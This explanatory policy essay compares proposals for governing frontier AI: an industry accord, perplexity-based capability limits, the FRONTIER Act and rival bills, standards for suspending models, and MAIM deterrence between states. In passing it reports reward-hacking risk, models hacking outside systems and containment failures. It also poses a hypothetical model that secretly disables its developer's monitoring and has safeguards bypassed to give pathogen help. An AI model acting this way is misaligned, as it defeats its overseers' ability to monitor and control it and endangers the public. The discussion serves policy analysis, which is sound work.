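In his October 2026 Brookings article *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The wording of the audit clause supports him. Auditors check whether controls operate as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could pass. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers specifies a capability at which development must stop. The accord does give boards a duty that they can't easily disclaim after an accident, which may matter to shareholders and courts even though the text sets no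 penalty.

### Limits measured by perplexity

Two months later, on 30 November, OpenAI proposed the kind of stopping point that the accord lacks. Altman and Brockman called on frontier developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's abilities improved. They argued that good alignment wouldn't be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

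The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. The test gives the model a text that it hasn't seen and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. For *n* fragments:

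loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the next three fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely fragments. A better model that gave each fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

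OpenAI measures its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the losses Pachocki disclosed. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
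| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Very small changes in loss have accompanied very large changes in ability, so negotiators would be arguing over differences of hundredths. No point on the loss scale marks human ability, so someone would have to decide which loss corresponds to an acceptable margin above it, and nobody has shown how to do that before training the model in question.

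Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that as the basis for a limit it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) highlights an example from his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, and the whole difference arose after pretraining.

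A cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". One danger is that a model rewarded for results can learn to get them by cheating. Loss figures also aren't comparable between companies, because each company measures loss on its own code, and repetitive code is easier to predict. A common test text would solve that problem, but it would have to be kept out of every developer's training data.

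Kaplan also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, an idea neither OpenAI essay mentions. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how compute is used. These measures are more directly related to recursive self-improvement, the danger Kaplan most wants to avoid, than a model's skill at predicting code is.

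### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal almost automatically. They are unlikely to excuse such an agreement because of its good motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices held that Congress should decide whether competition was too dangerous.

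On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim looks difficult to prove, because executives can share an opinion without agreeing to anything, and the law protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation. A shared limit on capability would be much easier to challenge in court. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that companies could adopt individually, and a company acting alone may slow down as much as it likes. But if all of them adopted the same limit after discussing it, a court might infer an agreement.

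Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. Courts weigh the benefits of shared technical standards against their harm to competition, so companies can probably exchange test methods or warnings about accidents without special protection. An agreement to stop training at a certain point carries more antitrust risk. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't provide antitrust immunity for the regular meetings promised in it, because only Congress can grant immunity, as it did for approved voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.

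Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies what the government didn't intend to challenge, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers.

### Whether the promises can hold

The usual objection to voluntary commitments is that competition undermines them. A company that keeps a burdensome promise loses ground to one that quietly breaks it, and each company knows its rivals have this incentive. The financial pressure is heavy. Basu reports that on the day of the accord OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings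 months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Companies sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But the pause followed a serious accident at OpenAI itself, so it is weaker evidence that a company would stop because a measurement had crossed an agreed threshold. A company would be more likely to stop if it could see that its rivals had stopped too, which it can't learn from a loss that each company measures privately. Embedded evaluators could provide that information if they were free to report what they found.

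Supporters reply that voluntary commitments can start at once, while legislation takes years, and that lawmakers can later turn tested practices into law. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* treats the companies' existing commitments as a basis for such legislation. California offers some support for the idea, having passed a law that covers part of the same ground as the accord. Congress, however, never turned the earlier promises that leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 into a general federal law on frontier AI. The Action Plan's pressure on state regulation also makes it harder to turn commitments into law.

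Voluntary commitments can be made quickly, which is a good reason to begin with them, particularly on matters such as audits where a company loses little by complying. Speed is a weaker reason to rely on them for a decision to stop. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the June order a step in the right direction. But he told CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, that the government must be able to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

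## Private development under licences, testing and a power to block

A legal power to block AI models would let the state stop dangerous ones without building AI itself. Companies would still design, train and sell AI, but under conditions set by law. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked Congress for such a system, and in July a bipartisan bill reached the House of Representatives.

### The case for binding rules

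Governments already manage dangerous technologies that they don't build. The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify an airliner's design before American airlines can fly it, and it can later ground every plane of that design. Those airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because the safety data were inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. Nuclear power companies need a licence to operate a reactor, and government inspectors work permanently at each American plant.

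Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. He would require qualified third parties to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and that by the time a technology's effects can be foreseen, it is difficult to control. For those reasons Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. Amodei thinks the dangers are now clear enough to regulate, and that AI may later need stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further immediately.

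Licensing can also fail. The aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The nuclear regulator approved no new power reactor between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand were partly to blame. Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process. An AI model would be obsolete long before then, so its testers would have to work much faster, and they would also have to be independent of the developer.

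The strongest argument for a statute may be that the American government already blocks models without one. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable model as a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria" (ARI 2026). A law could specify the criteria and give companies a way to appeal.

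### One model's path through the process

The main frontier AI bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In September, LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Suppose it were in force and a fictional company called Calder were about to train a model called Heron.

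Under the law, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, which over the past three years have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Calder has taken in $9 billion and spent $14 billion, so it counts as very large. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller firms. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance, a charge the spending test partly answers.

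Thresholds go out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with 10²⁶ / 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, without being covered by the law. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, but may only raise them. Congress could fix this by letting the Under Secretary lower them too. A threshold based on capability would last longer, but officials would have to test a model to find out whether the law covered it.

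Calder doesn't need permission to start training. It must file a statement naming its main owners, pay a fee and publish a framework that explains how it limits catastrophic risks and protects its model weights from theft. An outside auditor checks each year whether Calder follows the framework. As with the White House accord, a company could pass this audit by following a weak framework. The bill therefore requires very large developers to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework is adequate.

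Adequate means that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. In principle, a very useful model could pass this test while being quite dangerous, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either the benefits or the risk.

Calder chooses and pays its evaluator. The Under Secretary can license an evaluator only after finding that it is independent of the industry, and must revoke the licence if the evaluator's methods become obsolete. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this design because evaluators can update their methods, whereas technical standards written into a statute would soon be outdated. But there are too few qualified evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a similar plan from OpenAI, warned that most of what the system needs "has yet to be built". Under the FRONTIER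 Act, Calder's duty to hire an evaluator would not begin until a year after an evaluator with spare capacity had been licensed. ARI would have the government do the evaluations first and hand them over gradually if a healthy private market develops.

When training ends, Calder keeps Heron inside the company and uses it to help build the next model. Rules that apply only on release would not cover this stage, when a model could already escape or accelerate research. The FRONTIER Act extends the evaluator's work to internal use and requires Calder to send the government a summary of the risks every three months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve the next,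 and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

Suppose Heron then secretly disables some of Calder's monitoring software during an ordinary task. If this shows that the catastrophic risk is materially higher, Calder has 72 hours to report it. The evaluator concludes that its last favourable assessment is no longer valid, and has seven days to send a new one to Calder and the government. Calder then has a week to propose a remedy, and the evaluator has another week to judge it.

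Calder repairs the monitoring and releases Heron with a public report on its risk assessments. Nobody has approved the release, because the bill licenses evaluators, not models. This is closer to how the United States regulates cars than how it regulates drugs, since carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards and the regulator can order a recall.

A month later the evaluator discovers a simple trick that gets around Heron's safeguards, after which the model gives useful help with making a dangerous pathogen. If the evaluator judges the risk imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend Heron on this timetable:

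- Day 0: a provisional order takes effect when Calder receives it. Calder normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent.
- Day 10: the deadline for Calder to request a hearing.
- Day 40: the deadline for the Secretary's decision, if Calder waited until day 10.
- Day 45: the provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.
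- Day 135: a final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings.

Calder could be fined up to $10 million for each day it disobeyed the order, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. The order works if Heron runs only on computers that Calder controls. If Calder had published Heron's weights, people elsewhere could keep using their copies.

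### How four texts compare

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Before a House committee | Under revision by Anthropic | Introduced in 2025 | Law |
| **Compute threshold (operations)** | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ in the framework behind it | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| **Main evaluator** | Private body with a government licence | Private body that registers with the government | Department of Energy | The developer, supervised by the European Commission |
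| **Who can stop a model** | Secretary of Commerce | Federal court | Nobody may release a model outside the testing programme | European Commission |

The two compute thresholds are far apart. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put it above the lower threshold and well below the higher one.

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October 2026, while the company was circulating it in Congress. The draft grew out of a June proposal in which Anthropic (2026) combined duties for developers with public investment in resilience against biological and cyber attacks. According to Quartz (2026), the June proposal included the 10²⁵ threshold and would have let the government block or delay a dangerous model.

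Both American texts from 2026 rely on private evaluators, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could never set standards for these evaluators, and because the draft would also override state laws on outside evaluation, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failed containment and automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic told lawmakers its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

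The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would instead make developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Violators would face steep daily fines, and the department would have to plan a permanent system of oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text also calls for options to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation. A testing programme might therefore lead to public ownership, although the bill wouldn't nationalise anything.

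In Europe the duties are already law. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or order a model off the European market, but developers don't need its approval to release a model.

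Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that companies can choose to sign. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines on incidents is binding, but that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. The Commission has promised signatories "increased trust", which gives companies a good reason to sign. American states have also been cautious. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

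### How much proof it should take to stop a model

Ackerman and others have criticized the danger threshold in Anthropic's draft, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, and both texts require the danger to be imminent. The more important difference between them is whether the model stays available while the government makes its case.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can suspend a model before any hearing. If the company requests a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information for a reasonable belief. The hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, and no court can intervene until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds. Even then, judges can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary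 or otherwise unlawful. They would ask whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and given rational reasons, which is much easier for the government to show than that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic's draft requires Commerce to persuade a federal court before restricting the model, so Heron would stay on sale while experts argued over what the pathogen test proved. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

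Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the standard shouldn't be so high that the government never uses the power. He compared the procedure to urgent court action over workplace hazards. Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse, since within a few months the administration labelled it a supply chain risk and forced it to withdraw two models. With a weak standard of proof, a president could threaten any developer with the loss of its main product, which would also hurt every business that relied on it.

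Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, takes the possibility of abuse seriously but thinks Anthropic is putting its business interests first. He argues that a mistake with frontier AI, unlike ordinary workplace hazards, could be impossible to undo, so he would take the model down first and argue afterwards. He notes that even in workplace cases a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He also wants a formal procedure, because he thinks the improvised action against Fable did lasting damage to American relations with allies.

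The right standard depends on how much harm the model could do. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is correct, *H* the harm that a suspension would prevent, and *W* the cost of suspending a safe model. A suspension is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

Suppose a mistaken suspension costs $1 billion. If the danger would also cost $1 billion, the government should act only when the warning is more likely right than wrong. If the danger would cost $99 billion, the government should act whenever the warning has more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. Political abuse raises *W*, as Anthropic's argument implies, but *H* would still be far larger for a catastrophe that kills millions. A high standard of proof is also hardest to meet for loss of control. A laboratory can demonstrate that a model gives help with a pathogen,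 but the evidence that a model will escape may be only a few episodes of odd behaviour.

These considerations favour letting the Secretary act first, but they don't justify making a company wait up to 45 days for an independent judge. Federal courts generally limit a restraining order issued without notice to 14 days, and Congress could require a judge to confirm a suspension within a similar period. The model would stay offline while the case was argued, and a Secretary who abused the power would have to defend the decision in court within two weeks.

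### Whether work would move abroad

Strict rules in one country could encourage developers to leave, but moving wouldn't necessarily free them from those rules. The FRONTIER Act applies to models that companies use or offer in American commerce, and the EU Act to models on the European market, wherever they were trained. Calder could train Heron overseas, but it would have to give up its American customers to escape the American rules.

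Developers that don't need those customers are a harder problem. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter, so he thinks domestic rules would probably need an international agreement alongside them. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

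This objection has little force against incident reports or security standards, which need not delay a model much. It matters more for the proposed speed limit, because two waits of 90 days would delay American developers by about six months, and China's best models are only some months behind.

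## Deterrence, restraint and resilience between rival states

Domestic rules can slow a country's own developers, but they don't bind another state's project. A government that fears such a project could threaten to sabotage it, offer reassurance and hope for the same in return, or prepare to withstand whatever the rival does. Threatening sabotage has received the most attention.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a plan for the United States. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. Their plan relies on deterrence to stop any state from dominating the others through AI, nonproliferation to keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists, and competitiveness to keep the American economy and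 armed forces strong. They reject a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, arguing that rivals would detect it and try to stop it.

### Why states would threaten sabotage

The deterrent part of the plan is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American laboratory is about to let AI systems design their own successors with almost no human supervision. If this works, the United States might get weapons that overwhelm China's armed forces and perhaps its nuclear deterrent. If the laboratory loses control, China is still in danger, because an escaped system wouldn't stay within American borders. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that a loss of control would threaten even America's allies.

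An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would do nothing to prevent an accident, and Chinese leaders might not believe it. They also couldn't safely wait, since a finished superintelligence might help its owner block any attack, so they would want to disrupt the project while it was still vulnerable. American leaders would reason the same way about a Chinese project. If each government expects this of the other, neither should try to gain dominance.

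A state that wanted to stop a rival could climb a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. Interfere covertly, so that training goes badly.
3. Launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the infrastructure that supports them.
4. Attack data centres physically.
5. Threaten things the rival values that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that states will end up in this situation even if nobody plans it, because the motive and the means already exist. Their proposals are mostly meant to make it less dangerous. Governments would tell one another which actions would bring which response, so that nobody mistakes a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would prepare cyberattacks that could disable a project without bombing it, and build large data centres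 far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. They would learn to distinguish a threatening project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, and would eventually allow some form of inspection.

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to fortify their AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation, because under MAIM each side's vulnerability helps reassure the other.

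### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence works only on those with something to lose, so it's little use against a terrorist group that wants help making a pathogen. For that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls modelled on those for nuclear, chemical and biological materials. Governments would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Exporters would need licences, officials would track where each chip went, and inspectors would check that it was still there. Chips could also carry features that report their location or disable them for unauthorised users.

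Keeping track of chips would not help if somebody copied the model weights, so developers would guard the weights and vet the people with access to them. Developers would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and would check the identity of customers who need sensitive capabilities for legitimate work.

These proposals are hard to reconcile with MAIM, which calls for security strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals but not a superpower. Security measures can't be targeted so precisely. Better staff vetting, for example, would hinder Chinese agents as well as criminals, and a government that wanted to keep its companies' secrets from China would be unlikely to settle for the weaker standard. A government that did accept exposure to Chinese sabotage would also be accepting a higher risk of theft, and preventing theft was one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a state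 project.

The advice on competitiveness is more conventional. The United States would make more of its own AI chips, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply, and would secure its supply of drones. It would also make it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate, and write laws to establish who is responsible for what AI agents do. Most of this would be useful even if MAIM failed. But a state can't easily tell whether a rival is investing in chips to keep up or to pull ahead, so the push for competitiveness could cause alarm that states would then have to manage through deterrence.

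### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, but the two differ greatly. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel was a teaching aid and that the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
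|---|---|---|
| **What a state threatens** | The rival's cities and armed forces | The rival's AI projects, at least at first |
| **When it would act** | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| **What evidence it needs** | Signs of an attack, such as missile launches and explosions | A judgement about the progress of secret research |
| **Whether the victim can recover** | Perhaps never | Usually, by rebuilding and trying again |

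Under MAD, a state that does nothing is fairly safe because its rival has no reason to strike first, whereas under MAIM a state can provoke an attack by doing AI research inside its own borders, or by seeming to. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This is a closer comparison than MAD, but China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to answer an American strike.

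They add that MAIM doesn't require a state to know who sabotaged it, since the risk of sabotage can deter it anyway. That is true of a general fear of sabotage, but an attack meant as a specific warning can be misread, because a laboratory whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its own engineers or the wrong country.

### Whether rivals can see a project nearing success

A state needs to know roughly how far its rival has progressed before it can decide whether to attack. Jason Ross Arnold examined this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

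Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they're imperfect guides to progress, which also depends on algorithms that don't appear in satellite pictures. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its leading American counterparts, partly because of better algorithms. R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, although American intelligence had been watching Chinese AI for years.

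Progress could also be too fast for spies to report on, or spread across too many laboratories to follow. Spying may be easier for China, since American companies have weak security and work in an open society. American agencies face closed institutions, although Chinese companies publish the weights of many models. An agent who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal something useful, and the rival can't know which the agent came to do. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false reports that its research was going badly.

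Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was about to build superintelligence, or might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. False alarms could be common. Suppose that 5 per cent of the projects under watch are dangerous, and that analysts flag 90 per cent of these but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about two alarms in three would be false.

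Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They note that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that a well-resourced intelligence service can get into most laboratories. They want governments to improve visibility through transparency and verification, and argue that a credible threat of sabotage would give states a reason to agree to inspections.

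Uncertainty would exist even without MAIM, but the doctrine affects what governments do about it. A state that plans to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds can't wait as long for better intelligence as one that plans to withstand the rival's success, so it will act on more false alarms.

### Where the red line is

Even perfect intelligence would be of limited use if nobody knew what should trigger sabotage. Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), responded to the strategy within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that neither side could easily tell when the critical moment in a rival's development had arrived. A ban on "AGI" would not help, because people don't agree on what AGI is.

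Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be a useless red line and instead propose "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, not research in which AI assists people. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. If talks between governments failed to clear up the ambiguity, early and limited sabotage could show that a state had crossed a line.

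These analogies don't transfer very well. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas autonomous research would take place inside a company's computers. Courts decide what "reasonable" means when two parties disagree, but the United States and China have no such court. The word "fully" is also a problem because AI already does a growing share of the research at leading American companies, and people still supervise it. A company could reduce that supervision a little at a time without its rivals ever seeing an obvious change.

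Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say months to years, and that better transparency would let states agree on earlier lines. In an interview with Lawfare, a legal publication, Hendrycks preferred to talk about specific capabilities instead of AGI. But when the interviewer suggested that superhuman skill in cyberattacks or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, he said it would depend.

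*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues instead that the line depends mostly on the gap between rivals. If China's AI always remains nearly as good as America's, China is unlikely to lose its independence, however good both become. This helps explain the fear behind MAIM, but it also means the line can move, because a project that was tolerable when the countries were level could become intolerable once one had fallen a year behind. The weaker state could also find itself in danger because its own research had gone badly.

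### Whether sabotage would be enough

Sabotage might not work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which gives up its project in response to a threat loses about as much as a state whose rivals destroy the project, so it might as well keep going and hope the project survives.

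Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop superintelligence altogether. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on defence, which slows its research. If it ignores warnings and refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions, and other states can plan accordingly. Their most important point is that rivals would aim their threats at especially risky methods, above all recursion, so the threatened state could give up those methods and keep the rest of its AI industry.

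A small calculation helps to show why this matters. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the bid, *C* the extra losses a failed bid would bring, and *L* the value of the slower AI development that rivals would tolerate. If a sabotaged state ends up with neither *V* nor *L*, a bid for dominance is worthwhile when

(1 − *s*)*V* − *sC* > *L*

RAND's objection amounts to setting *L* and *C* at zero, in which case a state should race whenever sabotage has any chance of failing. But if winning is worth 100 and tolerated development 30, a bid is worthwhile only if sabotage works less than 70 per cent of the time, even with no extra losses. If a failed bid also loses the state 20, the threshold falls to about 58 per cent.

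So MAIM could deter a state even if sabotage is unreliable, provided that rivals leave its other AI work alone. If they can't tell recursion from ordinary research, they may attack both, which would remove the state's incentive to hold back. Threatening heavier losses would also strengthen deterrence, but much of *C* would be the risk of a wider war.

Delay is easier to achieve than a permanent stop, and Hendrycks and Khoja ask only for a delay of some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. They note that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Whether such a delay is worth the danger depends on how governments use it. Without an agreement at the end, the targeted state would resent the interference and rebuild with better defences.

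### Whether the threat would start a war

Rehman and colleagues considered MAIM highly unstable. They expected each government to study the other's research with almost paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Arnold's scenario, American officials consider attacking first because they believe China will attack if it thinks they're close to superintelligence. Chinese officials know this and have the same reason to attack first. This could happen even if neither country is close to superintelligence.

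Hendrycks and Khoja think their critics blame MAIM for a danger it is meant to reduce. They argue that if governments are rational and don't cooperate, a race to superintelligence will lead to escalation even without it. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of stealing the leading models or disrupting their development. MAIM would replace improvised attacks with known steps and regular communication. They also reject the complaint that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because in their view the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor.

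This reply depends on whether states would attack without a doctrine that calls for it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are sceptical. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they argue that MAIM relies on a series of claims, beginning with the idea that superintelligence leads to world domination. They and Abecassis also doubted that governments would have the foresight to act aggressively in time. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rivals or prepare attacks on their computers, because that's already their job.

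That shows governments would have plans ready, but attacking a nuclear power is a much bigger decision, and Mazarr finds little sign that either country is close to making it. American officials assume they're ahead and can stay there, and most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, a formal threat of sabotage would add a danger that is mostly absent today. Such a threat might become more useful if both governments believed a decisive moment was near, but by then they would have less time to agree on the rules.

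### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

Mazarr's alternative assumes a slower transition. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Even a brilliant system would need time to test scientific discoveries and to manufacture anything based on them. He therefore worries less about a sudden loss of power to a rival than about a growing series of serious incidents, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own. In February 2026, he thought the first such incident might come within months. The containment failures that AI companies disclosed later that year fit part of this forecast.

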